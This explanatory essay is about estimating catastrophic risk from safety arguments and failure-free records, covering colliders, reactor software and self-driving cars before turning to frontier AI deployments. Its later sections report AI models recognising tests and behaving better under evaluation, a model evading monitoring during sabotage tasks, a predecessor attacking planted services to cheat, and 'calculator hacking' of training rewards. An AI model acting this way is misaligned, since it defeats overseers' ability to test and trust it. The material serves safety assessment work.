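Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts. The theory is the general background knowledge, the model applies it to the case at hand, and the calculation gets a number out of the model. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model consists of the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved, along with a decision about which bodies to include. If T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C that the calculation is correct, then

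P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for asteroids but not for electrons. The formula treats mistakes in calculation as independent of the other two kinds. This is convenient but doubtful, since a rushed team may well make calculation mistakes along with the others.

An argument's theory, model and calculations can each be wrong, and each has failed in practice. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay generates heat. In 1954 the designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999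 NASA lost a Mars probe to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

The NRC's categories of parameter and model uncertainty cover doubts that analysts know they have. Ord and colleagues object that these categories exclude mistakes people don't notice. An omitted hazard can be a fault in the model, as with lithium-7, or in the theory, as with the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer.

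### How often arguments fail

There are no reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues borrow figures from elsewhere:

- Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.
- Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations.
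- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly through rounding and transcription.
- Audits of working spreadsheets found errors in about 88%.

The formula needs the rate of flaws serious enough to undermine a safety conclusion, and none of these figures measures it. Retractions undercount such flaws because many bad papers are never retracted, while the spreadsheet figure includes errors that change nothing important. Ord and colleagues accept that physics may be less prone to error than medicine. They treat 1 in 1,000 as a modest guess at the chance that an argument is flawed, and the evidence does not support a more precise figure.

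Some tiny probabilities can be trusted. Lotteries rely on probabilities below one in a million, and these are reliable because the model is simple and every draw tests it.

It may be possible to get better figures for engineered systems. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, urge companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims turned out wrong, and how badly. In aviation, such a study could use the orders that authorities publish to fix dangerous flaws in aircraft they have already approved, but frontier AI has no comparable history yet.

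### The collider reports

Ord and colleagues tested their argument on particle colliders. Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, New York, or the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. A collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light, create a strangelet (a hypothetical clump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself), or create a black hole that swallows the planet.

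The main argument for the LHC's safety was that cosmic rays hit the Earth with more energy than any collider can produce. CERN's official review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), calculates that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth, "and the planet still exists". It concludes that there is no basis for any conceivable threat.

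The comparison has a gap because anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving fast and may leave the Earth before doing harm, while a collider can create slow particles that stay. Physicists can close the gap, but only by adding steps to the argument. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in an influential analysis that put the strangelet risk from RHIC below 2 in a billion per year. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%. For the risk from such an error to stay within the reported limit, the chance of catastrophe given an error would have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million.

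Physicists made mistakes when assessing the risk that the RHIC particle collider would destroy the Earth. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent recounts that the first version of a safety review said upper limits on this risk as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". With 6 billion people alive, a risk at that limit would mean 600,000 expected deaths. The reviewers withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. Kent also misstated one of their limits by a factor of two, an error he corrected in 2015.

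A subtler flaw was relying on the Earth's survival as evidence that such catastrophes are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that this evidence is weak, because observers always find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets don't. They offered a replacement argument when RHIC had already been running for five years. It was based partly on how late in the history of the universe the Earth formed, and it put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

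Ord and colleagues present this as a flaw that was found and fixed, but Kent disputed the fix in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. The Earth's late formation is evidence only against catastrophes that could have ruined its region of space before it existed. A change in empty space might do that, but a passing strangelet would not. Tegmark and Bostrom did have separate evidence about strangelets, from the survival of other planets and old stars. Kent also objected to their assumption that natural collisions would cause such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as a collider. On cautious assumptions the ratio could be as low as 10, which would make their upper limit on the risk a hundred times too low.

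The case about black holes changed even more. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces its history. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN's 2003 report answered that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which no experiment had observed, and in 2004 a leading physicist questioned whether they would. CERN then commissioned more work, including a 2008 paper by the physicists Giddings and Mangano. Johnson writes that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation, but Ellis and colleagues still give it as their first defence. They no longer depend on it alone, because Giddings and Mangano had added two more:

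1. Black holes should evaporate.
2. If they did not evaporate, they should keep an electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped those that cosmic rays created, and it has come to no harm.
3. If they were stable and also neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not accept the safety report as conclusive. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality were seriously flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to meet that limit. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

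The history of these reports is good evidence that experts can miss flaws in a high-stakes safety argument, but much weaker evidence that the colliders were dangerous. When one argument failed, others remained, and according to Kent the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. The LHC started up in 2008 without destroying the Earth, as nearly everyone in the dispute would have predicted.

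### The worst case

Engineers faced a similar problem with the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. In the early 1990s, the plant's safety case required that the software fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in that figure. Regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead, after a review showed that this was enough for the plant as a whole, partly because the plant had a simpler hardware backup. At one stage, people seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out when this reasoning is valid.

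Suppose an expert has a doubt of x about the claim that the risk is at most p, and so a confidence of 1 − x. She can say nothing more about her beliefs. The true risk is an unknown number, and the figure she should act on is its average, weighted by how strongly she believes in each possible value. To find the highest average consistent with what she has said, assume the worst in each case. If the claim is true, the worst possible risk is p. If it is false, the worst possible risk is 1, or certain failure. The average is then

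(1 − x) × p + x × 1 = x + p − xp.

For the running example, with 5% doubt about the claim of 1 in 10,000, this comes to

0.05 + 0.0001 − 0.000005 = 0.050095,

or about 1 in 20 per year. The formula treats x and p exactly alike, so the result can never be smaller than the doubt. To use 1 in 10,000 as a safe upper limit, the developer needs a doubt below 1 in 10,000, however low the risk it claims to have shown. At Sizewell, anyone who wanted to treat 1 in 1,000 as true on this basis would have needed 99.91% confidence in 1 in 10,000.

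This is the formula from Ord and colleagues with the chance of catastrophe after a failure set to 1, except that it uses doubt about the claim instead of doubt about the argument. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so a developer who thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed may have less than 5% doubt about the claim.

Bishop and colleagues consider the worst case too pessimistic to be useful on its own, though a record of operation without failures can lower it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini later replaced the worst-case probability of 1 with the highest risk that an assessor finds credible. If she is 99% confident that the risk is at most one in a billion, and sure that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000, her upper limit on the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the one-in-a-billion figure. Proving a risk of one in a trillion with the same confidence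 would barely change that limit.

### Objections and replies

A flawed argument can overstate a risk as well as understate it. Ord and colleagues argue that when the estimate is extremely low, practically any alternative is higher, so doubt about the argument should raise the estimate. This reasoning works for an estimate of one in a billion but is less secure for 1 in 10,000, because a developer who chose pessimistic inputs throughout may have overestimated the risk by more than any flaw would add.

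A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to estimate P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. In the table, only this probability varies, with the chance of a flaw held at 5% as in the running example.

| Chance of catastrophe per year if the argument is flawed | Total risk per year |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 6 in 10,000 |
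| 10% | 51 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 501 in 10,000 |

The total varies 500-fold across the rows of the table. Ord and colleagues agree that people have "very little idea" what value to use, and say that even crude estimates can change how one sees a risk. *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), a blog post on the collider dispute, accepts that the official estimates were of the wrong kind but adds that it is unclear what the right kind would be. The objection therefore holds against anyone who presents 6 in 10,000 as the corrected risk. It does not justify keeping the original figure of 1 in 10,000, because a developer who does so is also choosing a row of the table, the top one, and should justify that choice.

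Some readers objected that the argument would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping one won't destroy the world, and even a minute chance of such vast harm might seem to rule it out. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, so holding on to it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out.

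The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed made a similar joke about the LHC. He told the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule chance the collider would make dragons "that might eat us up", since quantum mechanics gives almost anything some probability. Johnson calls this a straw man. The critics were worried about a specific mechanism that physicists had published, whereas the quantum chance of dragons applies equally to any activity. Crease (2016) complains more broadly in *Unknown unknowns* that people who invoke unknown unknowns to close colliders do science a disservice.

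The reply about the pencil works because it compares acting with not acting. A chance of catastrophe counts against an act only if it is greater than the chance without the act. This comparison is harder to make for unlisted pathways, because no mechanism has been identified for them. People have dropped pencils countless times, whereas a new model may have abilities that nobody has released before. That novelty is some reason to expect more danger from releasing the model than from withholding it, though a developer might say that an unforeseen catastrophe is equally likely either way. It is a weaker reason than a known mechanism would be.

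Ord and colleagues add that their method could mislead only if decision theory itself were flawed. This second reply fails, because a correct method still gives wrong answers when given wrong numbers.

The correction is also an argument, so it might be wrong too. Ord and colleagues accept this and calculate the effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is mistaken and readers should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that their corrected figure of one in a million is right. The weighted average is about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's figure. With the same 90% doubt, the total in the running example would fall from 6 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000.

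Doubting the correction does not cancel it. However, the calculation assumes that if the correction is wrong, the report is right. The correction might instead be too small, if flaws are more common or more dangerous than the reader supposed, and a further round would then raise the total. The formula does not guarantee that the rounds settle on a particular number. The worst-case limit does put a ceiling on them, but that ceiling depends on how much a person doubts the claim, which she has to decide by judgement. If her doubt is 5% after considering everything, including her own fallibility, the risk she should act on cannot exceed about 1 in 20.

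### When a second argument helps

A developer can reduce the chance of being left without a sound argument by adding another one for the same claim. The claim is then unsupported only if both fail, and the chance of that is

P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

The second factor determines how much the developer gains. Suppose that the second argument also has a 5% chance of a flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe if both arguments fail is still 1% per year.

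| Chance that the second argument fails if the first does | Chance that both fail | Total risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.25% | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.5 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 5% | 6 in 10,000 |

Independent safety arguments are hard to find. Kent warned that the theoretical and astronomical arguments for RHIC's safety were not independent, because physicists needed theory to interpret the astronomical evidence. AI developers face the same problem. Suppose a developer argues that tests show its model is incapable of serious sabotage, and also that monitoring would catch an attempt. A model able to hide its abilities from testers might also be able to deceive the monitors, so both arguments could fail for the same reason. Having another team repeat the calculations is a good way to catch arithmetic errors, but it does little to reveal errors in a theory that both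 teams share.

The black-hole arguments have an unusual advantage over independent arguments, because the flaw that would defeat the first makes the second more likely to hold. A black hole that did not evaporate could shed its charge only through a process that depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. According to Ellis and colleagues, that process would probably fail if Hawking radiation did.

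The second argument can also support a weaker claim. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini recommends "backup claims" of the form "even if my main figure is wrong, the risk is no worse than this". A backup claim would be unnecessary if the main argument were certain, but regulators like to see one, and Strigini thinks they are right. It lowers the chance of catastrophe if the main argument fails, rather than the chance that the argument fails. If the developer could show that the risk would be at most 1 in 1,000 per year even with a flawed main argument, the total would fall from 6 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000. That is almost as good as a second, fully independent argument for the original claim, and 1 in 1,000 may be much easier to defend. However, the flaw in the main argument must not also undermine the backup. If the model turned out to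 have hidden its abilities during testing, a limit on the number of users would still restrict some kinds of harm, but a second set of test scores would be worthless.

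## What a record without failures can show

A developer could point out that its model has run for some time without causing a catastrophe, instead of relying on an argument. How far this record supports the 1-in-10,000 claim depends on its length and on whether future use will resemble past use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against high values of p. By convention, statisticians often reject every value that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

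(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without cutting a bile duct can say with 95% confidence only that it happens in fewer than 1 in 100. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. The rule gives an upper limit on how often an event happens, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that treating this limit as the actual frequency can make unseen side effects look more common than they are.

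The 1-in-10,000 claim concerns one deployment over one year, so the natural trial is one deployment running for a year, or a system-year. Setting 3/n equal to 1/10,000 gives n = 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe. After one clean year, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% per year, and after ten clean years it gives 26%.

Counting conversations instead of years does not help. If the deployment handles a billion conversations a year (another invented figure), the claim requires each to have less than a 1 in 10 trillion chance of leading to catastrophe. The developer would need 30 trillion clean conversations, which would again take 30,000 years.

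The 95% means that a system riskier than the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this record. It is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand.

### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when computers began to run flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. On average, such a system runs for about 10 billion hours before failing. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allowed more than ten.

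Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how software's failure rate falls as engineers fix bugs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to find. Each successive bug takes longer to find because the remaining ones rarely cause failures.

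Testing faster than real time works for some systems. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run one in a tenth of a second, they could reach the same target in about 16 months. Flight-control software receives about ten inputs a second, so testing at that rate would save little time. Reactor shutdown software is easier to test because it acts only in emergencies, and testers can feasibly simulate 30,000 of them. A popular AI model is more like flight-control software, since testers would struggle to run it faster than its users do.

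### Even odds

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, and an observer starts out treating every rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, she weights each rate by the chance that it would have produced that record, which is e^(−λt₀). Averaging over the rates with these weights, she gets

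chance of surviving another t hours = t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for t hours without failing therefore has about even odds of running for another t hours. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before expecting even odds of surviving a billion more.

In the running example, the chance of a catastrophe in the year after t₀ clean years would be 1/(t₀ + 1), so the developer would need 9,999 clean years to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. The rule of three requires 30,000 because it gives an upper limit on the risk that holds with 95% confidence, rather than the average risk.

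Taken literally, the formula also gives even odds of a catastrophe in the second year after a first year without one. Hardly anyone would accept that forecast, because people know more about a system than how long it has run. But then most of their confidence comes from that other knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who sees 1,000 hours of testing without failure can conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours only if they essentially believed that before the test.

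A company might base such a belief on its previous products. If all n of them met a very high reliability target, and the observer again starts from ignorance, her probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If ten out of ten products met the target, the eleventh has a 1 in 12 chance of missing it. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the products are alike and that somebody confirmed the first ten met the target.

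Littlewood and Strigini accept that highly reliable software exists. Telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But they argue that nobody can know in advance that a particular product is this good. British nuclear guidelines dealt with this by never allowing safety-critical software to be credited with a failure probability better than 1 in 10,000 per demand. Civil aircraft guidelines set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good engineering practice. The later industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, though, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, it acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

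### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian analyst normally needs a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and often picks a distribution because it is convenient. This choice makes little difference with plenty of data, but it can determine the answer when there are no failures, so an arbitrary prior is dangerous. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by requiring much less than a complete prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. The manufacturer wants to show with 95% confidence that its car is at least as safe as American drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

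1. The assessor states only what she can defend. Suppose the engineers aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and she is 90% confident that they succeeded. She says nothing about how the rest of her belief is spread, except that no car can be perfect.
2. She finds the worst prior that fits. It puts 90% on a car that only just meets the engineers' target, and 10% on a car only just worse than human drivers. A much worse car would probably crash during the test and give itself away, so the most troublesome possibility is one that barely fails the claim.
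3. She updates on the clean record, multiplying each possibility by the chance that it would have produced n miles without a death.

If ε is the engineers' target, θ her confidence that they met it, and p the limit she wants to establish, her confidence in the limit after n clean miles is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so the record only has to raise the odds by a factor of about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, compared with 275 million by the rule of three. An assessor who began with 10% confidence in the target would need 476 million.

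In the running example, suppose the developer is 90% confident that the true risk is at most 1 in a million per year. It would then need about 7,500 clean system-years to support the 1-in-10,000 claim, which is a quarter of the 30,000 needed without that prior but still far out of reach. A developer that was already 95% confident in the target would need no record. Even a very long record could not support a limit below 1 in a million.

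So a reviewer should ask where the 90% came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car could have a simple safety system that can stop it without depending on machine learning. Engineers could verify that system by conventional methods, and the assessor could then look up how often systems verified the same way turned out to be sound. Developers of frontier AI have no such statistics for their models.

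The method is more useful to someone with large doubts. Without any record, a 5% doubt about the 1-in-10,000 claim meant that the risk to act on could be as high as about 1 in 20. The worst prior put that 5% on certain catastrophe, which one year without a catastrophe rules out. The table gives the worst case after longer records, calculated with the formula that Zhao and colleagues use for average risk.

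| Clean years | Highest average risk per year, given 5% initial doubt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 501 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 129 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 19 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 3 in 10,000 |

A short record without failures can therefore rule out a terrible system but can't confirm an excellent one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which uses the same reasoning. A company first deploys a few cars, so that a bad design can do only limited harm, and deploys more as the miles without failures accumulate.

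*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative", because a deliberately cautious limit can backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation. Zhao and colleagues agree about the danger. The worst prior for a 95% limit is not the worst for the average risk, so an assessor who reuses one for the other question will get an answer that is too optimistic. They recommend working out the worst prior afresh for each question. The candid approach would require a full prior, and it is doubtful that anyone has a defensible one for a new kind of AI system.

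### Whether AI deployments fit the mathematics

All these calculations assume that the conditions of use stay the same, the trials are independent, someone would recognise a failure, and the system does not change. Each of these assumptions is questionable for current AI models.

How reliable software is depends on how people use it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to calculate its reliability at one site from its reliability at the other. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By the end of the month, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model was also powering "dots", a line of always-on agents. A month of answering questions without failures would be weak evidence of how reliable the model is as an agent that acts unattended with new tools.

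Developers can at least test on realistic material. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They counted several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and compared the rates with those after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, which they predicted at 1.7 cases per 100,000 but found at 35.2, about 21 times as many. Differences between the simulated tools and the real ones seem to have caused most of that error. Rates also often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this.

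Trials may also be less independent than they appear. A million copies of a model serving different users can count as many trials, because each user brings different requests. But the copies share any flaw in the model, and a single event, such as a change to a tool they all use, could trigger it in all of them at once. For that kind of danger, a million copies running for one year provide one year of evidence. Many runs of similar tests have the same weakness. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could cheat on very hard hacking problems by attacking either of two planted services. It never did, whereas its predecessor mounted a substantial attack in 55% of runs. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere. More runs would make the estimate for those two services more precise, but they would not test the model's behavior toward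 any others.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where a failure on one run changes the chance of failure on the next. The assessor has to state how confident she is that the runs are dependent, and in which direction. This improves on assuming independence, but she still needs grounds for her answer.

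The value of a record without failures also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for them. When a study reports that a treatment had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how carefully the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If checkers catch only a fraction d of failures, and detect none in n trials, the limit given by the rule of three becomes 3/(d × n), so a team that misses half of the failures needs twice as many trials to reach the same limit. A catastrophe would usually be obvious, but developers can't wait for one. They have to look for smaller signs of trouble, as Anthropic does when it searches its models' transcripts, and a capable model might hide those signs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, when told to evade monitoring, sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without being caught.

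Williams and colleagues set out to detect new kinds of misaligned behaviour that occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations. By the rule of three, 100,000 conversations without a given behaviour would be enough to support the claim that its rate is below that threshold. In a deployment with a billion conversations a year, a behaviour just below the threshold could still occur almost 30,000 times a year.

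The system itself rarely stays the same for long. Less than three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added two related models, Sol and Luna, to its system card. Anthropic followed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with 5.1 versions within months. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more evidence such a change requires. Suppose the manufacturer updates the software in the car that has driven 69 million clean miles, just enough to support the claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old record carries over in full. If she is 99% confident, the new version must drive another 19 million clean miles, and if she is 80% confident, another 170 million.

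The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because she has a weaker belief about the new version. She was 90% confident that the old version met the engineers' target, but she believes only that the new one is no worse than the old, and the calculation uses the worst prior consistent with that belief. A bad fix may introduce a fault more serious than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini write that the potential loss of reliability is "unbounded".

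### Models that recognise tests

An AI model, unlike a car or a telephone switch, might behave better because it is being tested, and a clean test record would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves in use. Suppose a model always behaves safely when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of them. Only a fifth of the clean tests are then informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 15/n. If models recognised every test, a safe model and one that was safe only in tests would produce the same perfect record, and no number of further tests would help distinguish them.

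There is good evidence that models recognise many tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models showed signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, published by the think tank IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations when the UK AI Security Institute tested it, up from 72% for its predecessor. It revealed that it suspected a test in only 2.3% of interactions, so a model's written output is a poor guide to how often it recognises one. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model also did not always state such awareness.

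It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, compares episodes in which a model's written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test with episodes in which it did not. For one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of the episodes with signs of suspicion were unsafe, compared with 39% of those without. If suspicion caused this difference, simulated tests make the model look safer than it is. But suspicion may be more common in scenarios where the hazard is obvious. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, but carried out the instruction anyway.

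Experiments can show whether a model's thoughts about being tested change its behaviour or only accompany it, by adding or removing those thoughts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several such experiments, with mixed results. In one, the intervention changed how often models took covert actions, while another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. A model's recognition that it is being tested is therefore a serious threat to statistical evidence from tests, but there is no standard way to correct for it yet.

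Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely in replays as in real use, and far less often than in conventional tests. OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-6 Astra, simulating more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff.

A model could also behave well because it lacks a good opportunity to do harm, whether or not it can recognise tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. UK AISI cautions that its methods might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success. Such a model would also behave well in ordinary use, where good opportunities would be rare. Its clean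 record would be genuine and could grow for years, but would include almost no trials of the situation in which the model was dangerous.

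## Predicting rare failures from more frequent ones

When testers record only whether a system failed, a near miss counts the same as an easy success. They can learn more from the same trials by measuring how close each one came to failure. Similarly, an engineer can estimate how often a river will rise over a flood wall without waiting for floods. She looks at the highest water levels so far, measures how quickly they become rarer with height, and extends that pattern to the top of the wall.

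### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics behind such extrapolation. According to *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025), it helps analysts judge how plausible and how large future events beyond their records might be. Its key result concerns the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold. For a wide range of distributions, if the threshold is high enough, the chance that a value above it exceeds it by more than y is approximately

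(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the generalised Pareto distribution. The scale σ has the same units as the data, and the shape parameter ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how heavy the tail is:

- If ξ is negative, the tail stops at a finite value, σ/|ξ| above the threshold.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. Each further step of a given size divides the probability by the same factor.
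- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and far out it behaves like a Pareto distribution with index 1/ξ. The index of 0.55 for losses from nuclear accidents corresponds to a ξ of about 1.8.

An analyst therefore needs only two numbers to describe the tail, and can estimate them from values that are large but not catastrophic. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) uses the distribution to forecast losses, and one of its 95% ranges reaches about 5% beyond the worst loss on record. But the theorem doesn't determine how high the threshold must be. Raising it improves the approximation but leaves fewer data to fit.

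Forecasts far into the tail are very sensitive to ξ. Suppose the developer in the running example logs every incident involving its model and finds that ten a year cost more than $1 million. The scale σ is also $1 million, and a catastrophe is an incident costing over $1 billion, which is $999 million above the threshold. If ξ is 0.5, the chance that an incident above the threshold is a catastrophe is

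(1 + 0.5 × 999)^(−2) = 1/500.5² ≈ 4 in a million.

With ten such incidents a year, the risk is about 0.4 in 10,000 per year, which meets the 1-in-10,000 claim. Other values of ξ give very different answers.

| Shape parameter ξ | Chance of a catastrophe per year |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.03 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 in 10,000 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 in 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 8.6 in 10,000 |

Raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the risk by about six, and the claim no longer holds. The developer could not tell these values apart from ten years of records, which would contain about 100 incidents above the threshold. The standard error of the usual estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√100, or 0.15 at ξ = 0.5, so the 95% range would run from 0.2 to 0.8. Even with the scale held fixed, the predicted annual risk would run from 1 in 33 billion to 1 in 430 across that range.

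### Forecasting the worst query

Language models offer a more plentiful supply of near misses, because they usually choose their words partly at random. A model that refuses a dangerous request today might answer the same request once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They use it to forecast how dangerous the worst query in a large deployment will be, from a small test in which nothing went wrong. Their main method has four steps:

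1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability p.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, plot the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert that score back to a probability.

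The straight line amounts to assuming that ξ is zero for the transformed score. Jones and colleagues motivate this by analogy with how language models' errors shrink with more training, so the case for it depends mainly on how accurate the forecasts are.

In this invented example, the developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the score rises by 0.7 for each tenfold increase in rarity. The last three rows are extrapolations.

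| One query in | Exceeds a score of | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 1,000 | −1.9 | 1 in 800 |
| 10,000 | −1.2 | 1 in 28 |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 1 in 5 |
| 1 billion | 2.3 | 9 in 10 |

Asking each of the 1,000 queries once would probably reveal no failures. Yet the forecast is that a deployment with 100,000 queries will include a query that gets a harmful answer about a fifth of the times it is asked.

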